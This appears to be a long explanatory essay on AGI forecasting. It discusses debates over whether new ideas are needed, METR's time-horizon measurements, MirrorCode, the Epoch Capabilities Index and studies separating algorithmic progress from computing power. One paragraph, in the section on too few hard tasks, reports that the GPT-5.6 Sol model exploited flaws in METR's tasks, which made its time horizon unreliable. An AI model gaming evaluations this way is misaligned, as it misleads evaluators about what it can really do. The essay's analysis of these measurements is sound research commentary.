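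Benson-Tilsen's main example of what gets left out is forming concepts. A small child works out what a chair is largely alone and later attaches the word to the idea. Benson-Tilsen calls this having an idea "originarily", which differs from having a new idea, because billions of people had the concept of a chair before the child did. This difference makes the ability very hard to test. If a model uses a familiar concept correctly, the answer doesn't show whether the model worked the concept out or copied it. If evaluators accepted only concepts new to the world, most people would fail.

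The complaint that benchmark tasks are too short is weaker now that tests such as MirrorCode include much longer programming tasks, though these still have a clear measure of success. Benson-Tilsen's argument shows at most that AI could lack an important ability without any benchmark revealing it. Showing that AI does lack such an ability requires other evidence, and without a test, it is hard to get evidence that a sceptic would accept.

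### Is this a "god of the gaps" argument?

Demski suspects that the claim that AI lacks creativity is a "God of the gaps" argument. Such arguments credit God with whatever science hasn't yet explained, so God's role shrinks with each discovery. Similarly, a critic of AI could define creativity as whatever AI can't do yet and redefine it after every success. Demski says this is easy to do by accident, because almost any innovation looks obvious in retrospect.

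If the charge is right, Benson-Tilsen's line should have moved as AI improved. Between 2023 and 2025 it hardly did. The 2023 post says that language models have fixed, partial concepts, need too much data to gain new ones and can't rework them to fit new situations, and Benson-Tilsen was still defending those claims two years later. Benson-Tilsen also named three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

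- invent, on their own, many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting as those that people invent;
- do insightful science on their own;
- match the language models of 2025 with 300 times less training data.

AI's discoveries in 2026 are directly relevant to the first two. Benson-Tilsen also said in advance that some other successes, such as self-driving cars, would not be very surprising, which someone who changes the criteria after each success doesn't do.

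Other parts of the position are easier to criticise. Benson-Tilsen later suggested that the data figure should perhaps have been 1,000 or 3,000. When Demski asked whether someone could build a benchmark for making analogies, Benson-Tilsen answered that benchmarks were a poor way to test the important things and that the demand for concrete predictions could be a way to avoid understanding the argument. These doubts about benchmarks have a real basis, since a developer could satisfy the data condition by training a small model on the internal activity of a large one that had already learned from all the data. Benson-Tilsen would say that this missed the point, and would then be accused of changing the criteria. An outsider has no good way to tell whether such an objection is fair or an excuse.

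Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, since language models have often done what experts said would need a new approach. Kokotajlo would add "new concepts" to the list of gaps between benchmarks and automated research, but considers it a mediocre addition. The record is a good reason to distrust predictions that AI will fail at a particular task. It is weaker evidence that no new ideas are needed, because Benson-Tilsen also expected AI to succeed at many more tasks. One commenter on the dialogue complained that optimists can dismiss any failure by saying that developers have not had time to try.

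### Other accounts of what is missing

Many sceptics are more specific than Benson-Tilsen. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the mind has different parts that work in different ways, whereas a language model relies on one method, predicting sequences from large amounts of data. R&D World reports that he wants modular systems that combine several methods. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks often go wrong outside the range of their training, and he maintains that more data and computing power won't fix this. On this view, people may not need AGI for now, since specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, are already useful.

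The god-of-the-gaps charge fits some of Marcus's evidence better than it fits Benson-Tilsen's. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, Marcus listed AI mistakes such as mislabelling the parts of an elephant and drawing five hands when the user had asked for three. Developers can fix errors like these one at a time without settling whether the underlying method is adequate. Marcus also took the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 in 2025 as a sign that the gains from scaling were running out. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic makes it hard to argue that progress has slowed in general, though the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

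Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that making language models larger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He thinks machines need a model of how the physical world behaves, learned from sources such as video, so they can plan and predict the results of their actions.

The view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is less settled. Asked in 2023 what might make language models an economic disappointment, he named poor reliability, because people would still have to check every answer, but he did not expect this to happen. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise much worse than people and that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research.

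Others give a list of unsolved problems. Three come up especially often:

- *Continual learning.* A standard language model stops learning when its training ends. It can use what is in front of it during a conversation, but it doesn't build up skill over months in a job as a person does.
- *Data efficiency.* AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 games that people had played. At ten minutes each, those games would take more than 18 years to play without a break. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, makes efficiency of this sort central to the definition of intelligence.
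- *Hierarchical planning.* Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which may include stepping over a cat. People move easily between these levels, and if the cat gets up they change the step without abandoning the sandwich.

A panel of 24 researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) produced a similar list in 2025. According to The Decoder, it included long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world.

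Lists like these are easier to test than Benson-Tilsen's argument, but once somebody names a missing ability, developers can build a benchmark for it and start training, as one would expect from the retry argument. Kokotajlo also takes continual learning and data efficiency seriously, but thinks the field may soon solve both. The two camps can therefore agree on which abilities are missing and still disagree about whether achieving them requires new ideas or more engineering.

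Benson-Tilsen distrusts the lists for a different reason. People say "we just need X", and once somebody publishes a version of X, they conclude that nothing stands in the way. For example, AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go through self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Evolution, which produced human intelligence, also made organisms compete with one another. Benson-Tilsen argues that self-play still doesn't reproduce evolution's method, because competition in evolution, like children's play, has a much richer structure than a game against a copy of oneself. A product with a feature called "continual learning" could likewise fall far short of how people learn.

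Kokotajlo has pointed out that the absence of obstacles is sometimes enough for progress. Farmers bred better animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Benson-Tilsen answers that the breeders were choosing among genes that evolution had already refined, and that AI developers have no comparable stock of minds to choose from. They do have an enormous stock of human writing, so the disagreement depends on how much of human thinking that writing contains.

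### What researchers believe

AAAI (2025) also surveyed 475 people for the panel's report, and 76% said that "scaling up current approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. According to a summary by Teun van der Weij, 67% of the respondents were academic and 19% were corporate. Just over half were in North America.

The phrase "current approaches" in the survey question can cover everything researchers now do, and respondents may have disagreed about what counts as scaling it up. News reports often treated the survey result as a judgment about language models. TechSpot, for example, said the question was about adding computing power and data to current models, and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell criticising companies for investing so much in scaling without a comparable effort to understand it.

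The 76% may also represent a small number of people, because AAAI let respondents choose which themes to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, where AAAI warned of self-selection bias, and 36% answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% amounts to between 110 and 130 people, mostly academics.

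Even a perfect sample would leave the main question open, because the survey counts people who expect modest improvements to be enough together with people who expect to wait decades for a breakthrough. Demski, for example, doubted that larger training runs alone would be enough, so he might well have answered "unlikely" too. But he still thought superintelligence could arrive by 2030, because developers would also improve their methods.

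A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of prediction, gave a median of 2047. These dates are earlier than Benson-Tilsen's, but they are spread over decades, much as Benson-Tilsen recommends.

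The panel had raised its estimate of AI's likely effect on society by 2040 since the summer of 2025. Participants rated this effect on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 means a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The AI Futures forecasters shifted their forecasts further in 2026.

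By October 2025 Richard Sutton, who wrote the essay *The Bitter Lesson*, had publicly praised Marcus for pointing out the limits of language models. Marcus presents this as a reversal, but it is compatible with the essay's warning against building human knowledge into AI systems, since language models draw much of their ability from what people have already written.

The experts on the 2026 panel may still be slow to adjust. They predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

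## How are scores turned into a trend, and how far can it be extended?

The panel made that prediction in hours of human work because percentages on a single benchmark make a poor trend line. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from genetics to law. Since 2024, the best models have all scored between 88% and 93%. As Lee points out, nobody can honestly get much more than 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers moved on to harder exams, but there is no obvious way to convert scores on those into MMLU scores. To draw a trend over several years, researchers have to put easy and hard tests on the same scale. METR does this by timing how long people take to do the tasks, while the research organisation Epoch AI compares how the same models do on different benchmarks.

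### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the procedure for measuring it in March 2025 and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. The shortest take people about a second and the longest about 30 hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an estimate.

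The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely, and gives less weight to tasks that have many near relatives in the collection. When $t=h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is always shorter.

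For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so $\beta$ is about 0.6. With that slope, the model should succeed on 33% of 40-hour tasks and 17% of tasks that take 167 hours, roughly a working month. METR had no tasks that long, so both figures come entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an AI can work unattended. AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

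To get a trend, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line, which on this kind of graph means exponential growth:

$$H(T)=H_0\,2^{T/d}$$

Here $H_0$ is the starting horizon, $T$ is the elapsed time and $d$ is the doubling time. When it updated its tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019. The estimate was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

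The update also showed that the slope depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the older collection. Progress looked faster with the new collection because the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. These shifts came mainly from METR's revision of the tasks, and partly from random noise.

### From a working day to a working month

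Suppose we want to know when a model will have a horizon of 167 hours. Rearranging the formula gives

$$T=d\log_2\frac{H}{H_0}$$

Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon has to grow about 13.9 times, which takes 3.8 doublings. At seven months each, that is about 27 months from the model's release in February 2026, or spring 2028. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure was 5 hours, the wait is about 35 months, and if it was 66 hours, only about 9. The doubling time matters just as much:

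| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 hours | 35 months | 22 months | 15 months |
| 12 hours | 27 months | 16 months | 11 months |
| 66 hours | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months |

The table somewhat overstates the problem, because a real forecast would use the line through all the models and not a single point. Averaging over models removes some of the noise, but not errors that the models share. For example, if METR has overestimated how long its hardest tasks take people, every strong model's horizon will be too high.

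Requiring higher reliability also makes the projected date later. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is 70 minutes. If that horizon doubled every seven months, it would take about 50 months to reach a working month.

The people METR timed were new to each task, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than those of a professional who already knows the project. Naam mentions estimates that a specialist could be as much as ten times faster. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample was also very small and biased. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too. The doubling time would stay the same, but models would reach a horizon of one working month 3.3 doublings later, or almost two years at the seven-month rate. Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope of the trend.

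The choice of an exponential is an assumption. METR found that for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. METR left out S-shaped curves because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data could put the eventual ceiling almost anywhere. The good fit therefore shows that growth was exponential over that period, but not how long it will remain so.

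### The newest figures

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. For this update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used tasks that they estimated would take people far longer than those in the original collection, along with some more open-ended ones. The main results, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, are that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

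GPT-6 Astra reached week-long tasks sooner than the long-run trend suggested. In April, Lee calculated that models would reach them some time in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months, but GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon rose from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 40 in about seven months, doubling every four months. This is only a rough check, since METR used different tasks for the two models, but it fits the steeper recent trend better than the one that starts in 2019. On the steeper trend, models would reach tasks that take a working month about seven months after GPT-6 Astra, in spring 2027. If horizons doubled every seven months, it would take 14 months.

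Results were different on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month doubling therefore describes work that a computer can check, and progress on messier work may follow a different trend.

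### Too few hard tasks

A time horizon is reliable only if the collection includes plenty of tasks that the model fails. The January collection had 228 tasks, but only 31 were listed as taking people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the other 26 times were estimated. Once a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the results barely limit how long its time horizon could be, which is why the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was so high. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that collection.

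Reasonable changes to the analysis also matter more at this end of the scale. METR had published about 15% of its tasks, and when it left these out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Training on the published tasks could explain the drop, but Anthropic said it had not trained on any of them. Most of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks, and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at that kind of work.

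Oddly, failing easy tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon. When METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The curve has only one slope, and failures on very easy tasks make it shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

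The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR calculated that 80% of its estimates were within about a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. When METR tried to correct for this, the leading models' horizons fell by about 30%, but the plausible range was from no reduction to 60%.

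Cheating can make a time horizon almost meaningless. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited flaws in the tasks so often that its horizon depended on how METR scored those runs. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours, longer than a working month, if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

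Longer tasks, the obvious remedy, are expensive to add. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to do it. A commenter under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that getting even an incomplete set of human times for the existing tasks took several researcher-years. They expect the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length while the results become less meaningful, because most real work that takes more than 16 hours isn't self-contained.

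### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, makes long tasks out of existing software. The AI has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, using the documentation and a working copy of the original that it can run on any input, any number of times. Its version has to produce exactly the same outputs. All the programs take typed commands and return text, so a computer can do the marking.

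Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who leads the project, chose this design because the tasks can be made harder without inventing a new kind of task. The programs range from simple utilities to some with around 100,000 lines of code, such as Apple's programming language Pkl. In principle, the same format could extend to projects the size of the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines.

When Adamczewski discussed early results on Epoch AI's podcast, the hardest program that a model had definitely rebuilt was the reference version of CommonMark, which turns lightly formatted text into web pages. The original has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to rewrite it without AI, but called the guess extremely speculative. On the largest programs, models made substantial progress but didn't finish within a budget of about a billion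 tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write. His best guess was that they would finish with a bigger budget. Models had already saturated many of his early tasks before the project was released.

This is good evidence that models can keep a very long piece of work on track. It is harder to place on METR's graph, because nobody has timed people on the tasks. It may also overstate the length of the ordinary projects AI can handle, because a model can settle any question about what the program should do by checking the working copy, whereas a programmer on a month-long job usually has to find out what the client wants.

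A big program may also be less of a single task than it looks. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. A program's parts depend on one another more than those problems do, but an AI that can check each feature against the original may be able to work through many features one by one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

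Epoch AI's index doesn't need human times. As Epoch AI's *Overview* explains, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks and works out how hard each one is from the models that have taken several of them. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Psychologists developed this approach, item response theory, to compare students who had sat different exams.

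An invented example shows how benchmarks can be linked. Model A scores 50% on an old exam. Model B scores 90% on the old exam and 20% on a new one. Model C takes only the new exam and scores 70%. For simplicity, both slopes are 1 and the old exam's difficulty is 0. Then A's capability is 0 and B's is $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.2$. B's 20% on the new exam puts that exam's difficulty 1.4 above B's capability, at about 3.6. C's 70% puts its capability 0.8 above that difficulty, at about 4.4. We can now compare A with C, though they have no exam in common, and predict that C would score about 99% on the old exam.

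The real calculation estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, along with the uncertainty in each. It includes only models that have scored between 10% and 90% on at least four benchmarks, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. ARC-AGI, the first in the series of ARC puzzle tests, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. The formula gives a model with a capability of 169 an expected score of 99.3% on it, and a model at 174 a score of 99.8%. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 174, their expected scores would be 26% and 50%.

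Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, above the 169 of the other leading model, GPT-6 Astra. Scores have risen faster since late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, and Fable 5.2 is above even that faster trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is just one data point.

### What it means when scores rise together

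The index makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and there is good evidence that they do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at areas beyond software development, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends, though at very different levels. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

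The two scales also agree with each other. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on its index corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. GPT-6 Astra is 19 points above GPT-5, so by that rule its horizon should be 3.8 doublings longer. METR's January estimate for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, which gives about 50 hours for GPT-6 Astra, close to METR's measurement of about a working week. The same rule gives roughly 100 hours for Fable 5.2.

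The scores in the index can rise together for reasons other than a single underlying ability like general intelligence. Among children of different ages, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models tend to have more computing power, more data and more training in whatever their developers care about. If a company improved its models at chess and translation by two separate methods, the scores would still rise together from year to year.

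Comparing models of about the same age and size would give better evidence for a single ability. If a model that was unusually good at mathematics was also unusually good at tasks its developers had not trained it for, the passage of time would be a poor explanation. Models do have individual strengths, and Epoch AI calculates separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model might reach 160 in mathematics but only 155 overall. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using these separate scores to compare long-term progress between subjects, because the calculation puts them all on the general scale.

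A common factor also can't include abilities that none of the benchmarks test, which may include Benson-Tilsen's example of forming concepts. The common factor does support the narrower prediction that a model with a high index score will probably do well on the next similar benchmark.

### The units on the vertical axis

A score of 174 has meaning only in relation to other scores, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the formula's predictions. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. A score of zero would not mean that a model has no intelligence, and the scale has no maximum. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 16% higher than GPT-5's, but that does not make the model 16% more capable, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C.

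Differences between scores are more meaningful, but only if we accept the model behind them. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But if each index point multiplies the time horizon by the same amount, a steady rise in the index means exponential growth in the time horizon. So whether AI seems to be accelerating can depend on the units, even though both measures rank the models in the same order.

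METR's trend counts doublings in the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, and these doublings may not all be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

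By Lee's figures, the best models' time horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024. Most of that rise was across the easy stretch, so some of the apparent speed may come from the scale. The rise from three or four hours with GPT-5 to a working week with GPT-6 Astra came after the easy stretch and took only 13 months. Fithian's correction therefore makes the recent progress look more impressive by comparison, if the relationship also holds for METR's newest and longest tasks.

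METR has also tried using money as the unit. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement, and the AI is the better buy only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about $2,500 worth of human work. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Dollars have a clear meaning, but this result covers a single task, and METR regards its estimate of the cost of human work as very uncertain.

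### Where on the scale is AGI?

Even a perfect trend line can give a date for AGI only if someone specifies which value on the vertical axis counts as AGI. Readers of METR's first graph often skipped this step. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many took the graph as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, though the study provided little information about AGI.

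Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence can differ by decades depending on how it is defined. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Some of that gap is the time needed to put machines to work, but Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording the same definition can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

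If AGI depended only on the length of tasks AI can complete, the choice of threshold would have little effect on the date forecast by METR's newest trend. With a doubling every 3.6 months, multiplying the threshold by ten adds only a year. Starting from a working week in September 2026, the trend reaches a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months and a decade of work in about 32. The harder problem is that completing tasks of any length may not be enough, a possibility the AI Futures forecasters already take seriously for the full automation of coding.

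*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers the method behind Epoch AI's index a sound way to extrapolate capabilities, but warns that when growth is exponential or faster, the margin of error widens so quickly that the median forecast may be little use for decisions.

Sarma and colleagues recommend watching for specific events instead of waiting for a trend line to reach AGI. One example is AI independently completing software projects that would take a person several weeks. They think this should make people reconsider the assumptions behind forecasts that AGI will arrive late. The rebuilt CommonMark program may already qualify, if Adamczewski's guess about the human time is right and if a project still counts when the AI can consult a finished copy.

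## Do rising scores come from scale or from new ideas?

A smooth trend line doesn't show why scores are rising. Developers may be spending more on computing power, in which case progress could slow when the money runs short, as Demski expects around 2030. They may be making hundreds of small improvements, which would support the training claim, since a company can plan that sort of work. Or most of the gains may come from a few breakthroughs, which would support the new-ideas view, since nobody can schedule the next one.

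### Separating methods from computing power

Studies of this question usually start from a simple formula,

$$C=A\cdot T$$

where $C$ is a measure of capability, $T$ is the computing power that goes into training and $A$ is the efficiency of the methods. Nobody can observe $A$ directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, researchers infer it from whatever rise in capability the extra computing power doesn't account for, just as economists infer productivity from growth that extra workers and machines don't account for. A great idea, a hundred small fixes and an error in the data would all end up in $A$.

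Researchers estimate how fast $A$ grows by fixing a score and working out how much computing power developers needed to reach it in different years. In 2024, Ho and colleagues did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they found the computing power needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, a result that took 1,000 units of computing power would take about 138 units two years later. A 2022 study of image recognition found a similar halving time of nine months.

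Ho and colleagues' figure means that methods became about 2.7 times as efficient each year. Meanwhile, developers have increased the computing power in the largest training runs about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Spending therefore seems to have contributed more than better methods.

Price data support a similar answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed level of performance. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it attributed a roughly threefold drop each year to better methods. But the rate of algorithmic progress is highly uncertain, with estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (2026) ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year.

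These studies measure how quickly the computing power needed to reach an old result falls, but the argument about AGI is mostly about results that nobody has reached yet. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, allows that methods may improve faster at reproducing old results than at reaching new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore helps by estimating both how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls and how quickly capability rises at a fixed training budget.

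### Removing one innovation at a time

A fixed-score study measures the total improvement but not its causes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the total from its individual causes. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that this total was a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

They described each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method uses an amount of computing power $C$ and the new method matches its performance with only $C/f(C)$, the gain is $f(C)$. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much computing power.

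Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's leading language models. They varied one component at a time, such as the way the network keeps track of word order, and measured how much computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the changes cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, an older type of network, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for better data and other things they hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100.

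The missing gains could have come from innovations that help more at larger scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching to an early form of the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and amount of training data, which developers adopted after DeepMind's Chinchilla study in 2022, multiplied that by 3.7, and everything else together multiplied it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The first two changes account for 88% of the explained gains, measured on a logarithmic scale.

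A little algebra shows why the Transformer's advantage grows. Suppose the LSTM's avoidable error falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the Transformer's falls faster, as $bC^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>\alpha$. Setting the two errors equal gives

$$f(C)=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta}C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

The exponent of $C$ is positive, so the efficiency gain from the same idea grows with the compute budget. Suppose developers raise the budget every year but keep training Transformers of one fixed design, with the addition of "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of the developers' methods would grow by about 63% a year measured against LSTMs, but not at all measured against ordinary Transformers. The apparent progress in methods comes from the growing budget, which increases the advantage of the Transformer,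 an idea published in 2017.

This gives the new-ideas view some support, since one change of architecture accounts for 72% of the explained gains. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on new architectures. But supporters of the training claim can reply that developers then got years of progress from that one idea by adding computing power and making refinements, as Sutton's bitter lesson would suggest.

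The 352 figure is also a long extrapolation from very small models, and it is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve. The two large changes still explained most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25%. They ran no experiments on training data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another explanation for the result, which is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their budgets were growing. With flat budgets, they might have looked for and found other methods.

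There is little sign of a similar change since then. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether extra computing power has had a larger effect on scores in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, since the period from late 2022 to late 2023. All the estimates pointed to a larger effect, but none was statistically significant.

### Did reasoning models bend the trend?

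Gundlach and colleagues' analysis stops at 2023, a year before OpenAI released o1 and began the shift to reasoning models. Both of the main benchmark trends have since become steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong essay, gives a time-horizon doubling time of about 3.5 months for the models of 2024 and 2025, compared with METR's original seven months. That raises annual growth from 3.3 times to more than 10 times. The Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast.

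It is less clear that reasoning models caused the change. Bogaart and colleagues date the faster rise in the index to late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but the LessWrong essay dates it to early 2024. If the earlier date is right, something else must have started it. A trend fitted to a few leading models isn't precise enough to distinguish between dates several months apart.

A sudden surge in computing power seems an unlikely cause of the faster pace. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. However, developers can shift computing power between uses, and the LessWrong essay links the faster pace to the growing share that goes to reinforcement learning. A company can raise a small share much faster than its whole computing budget, but not for long. In one of the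 essay's scenarios, horizons go back to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate of the doubling time, about 3.6 months, shows no such slowdown so far.

Measures of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would largely miss the shift to reasoning models, because reasoning training comes afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues report a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that moving from a conventional to a reasoning model was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At the historical rate of improvement estimated by Ho and colleagues, better methods would have taken 28 months to produce the same gain. Reasoning models also cost substantially more to run.

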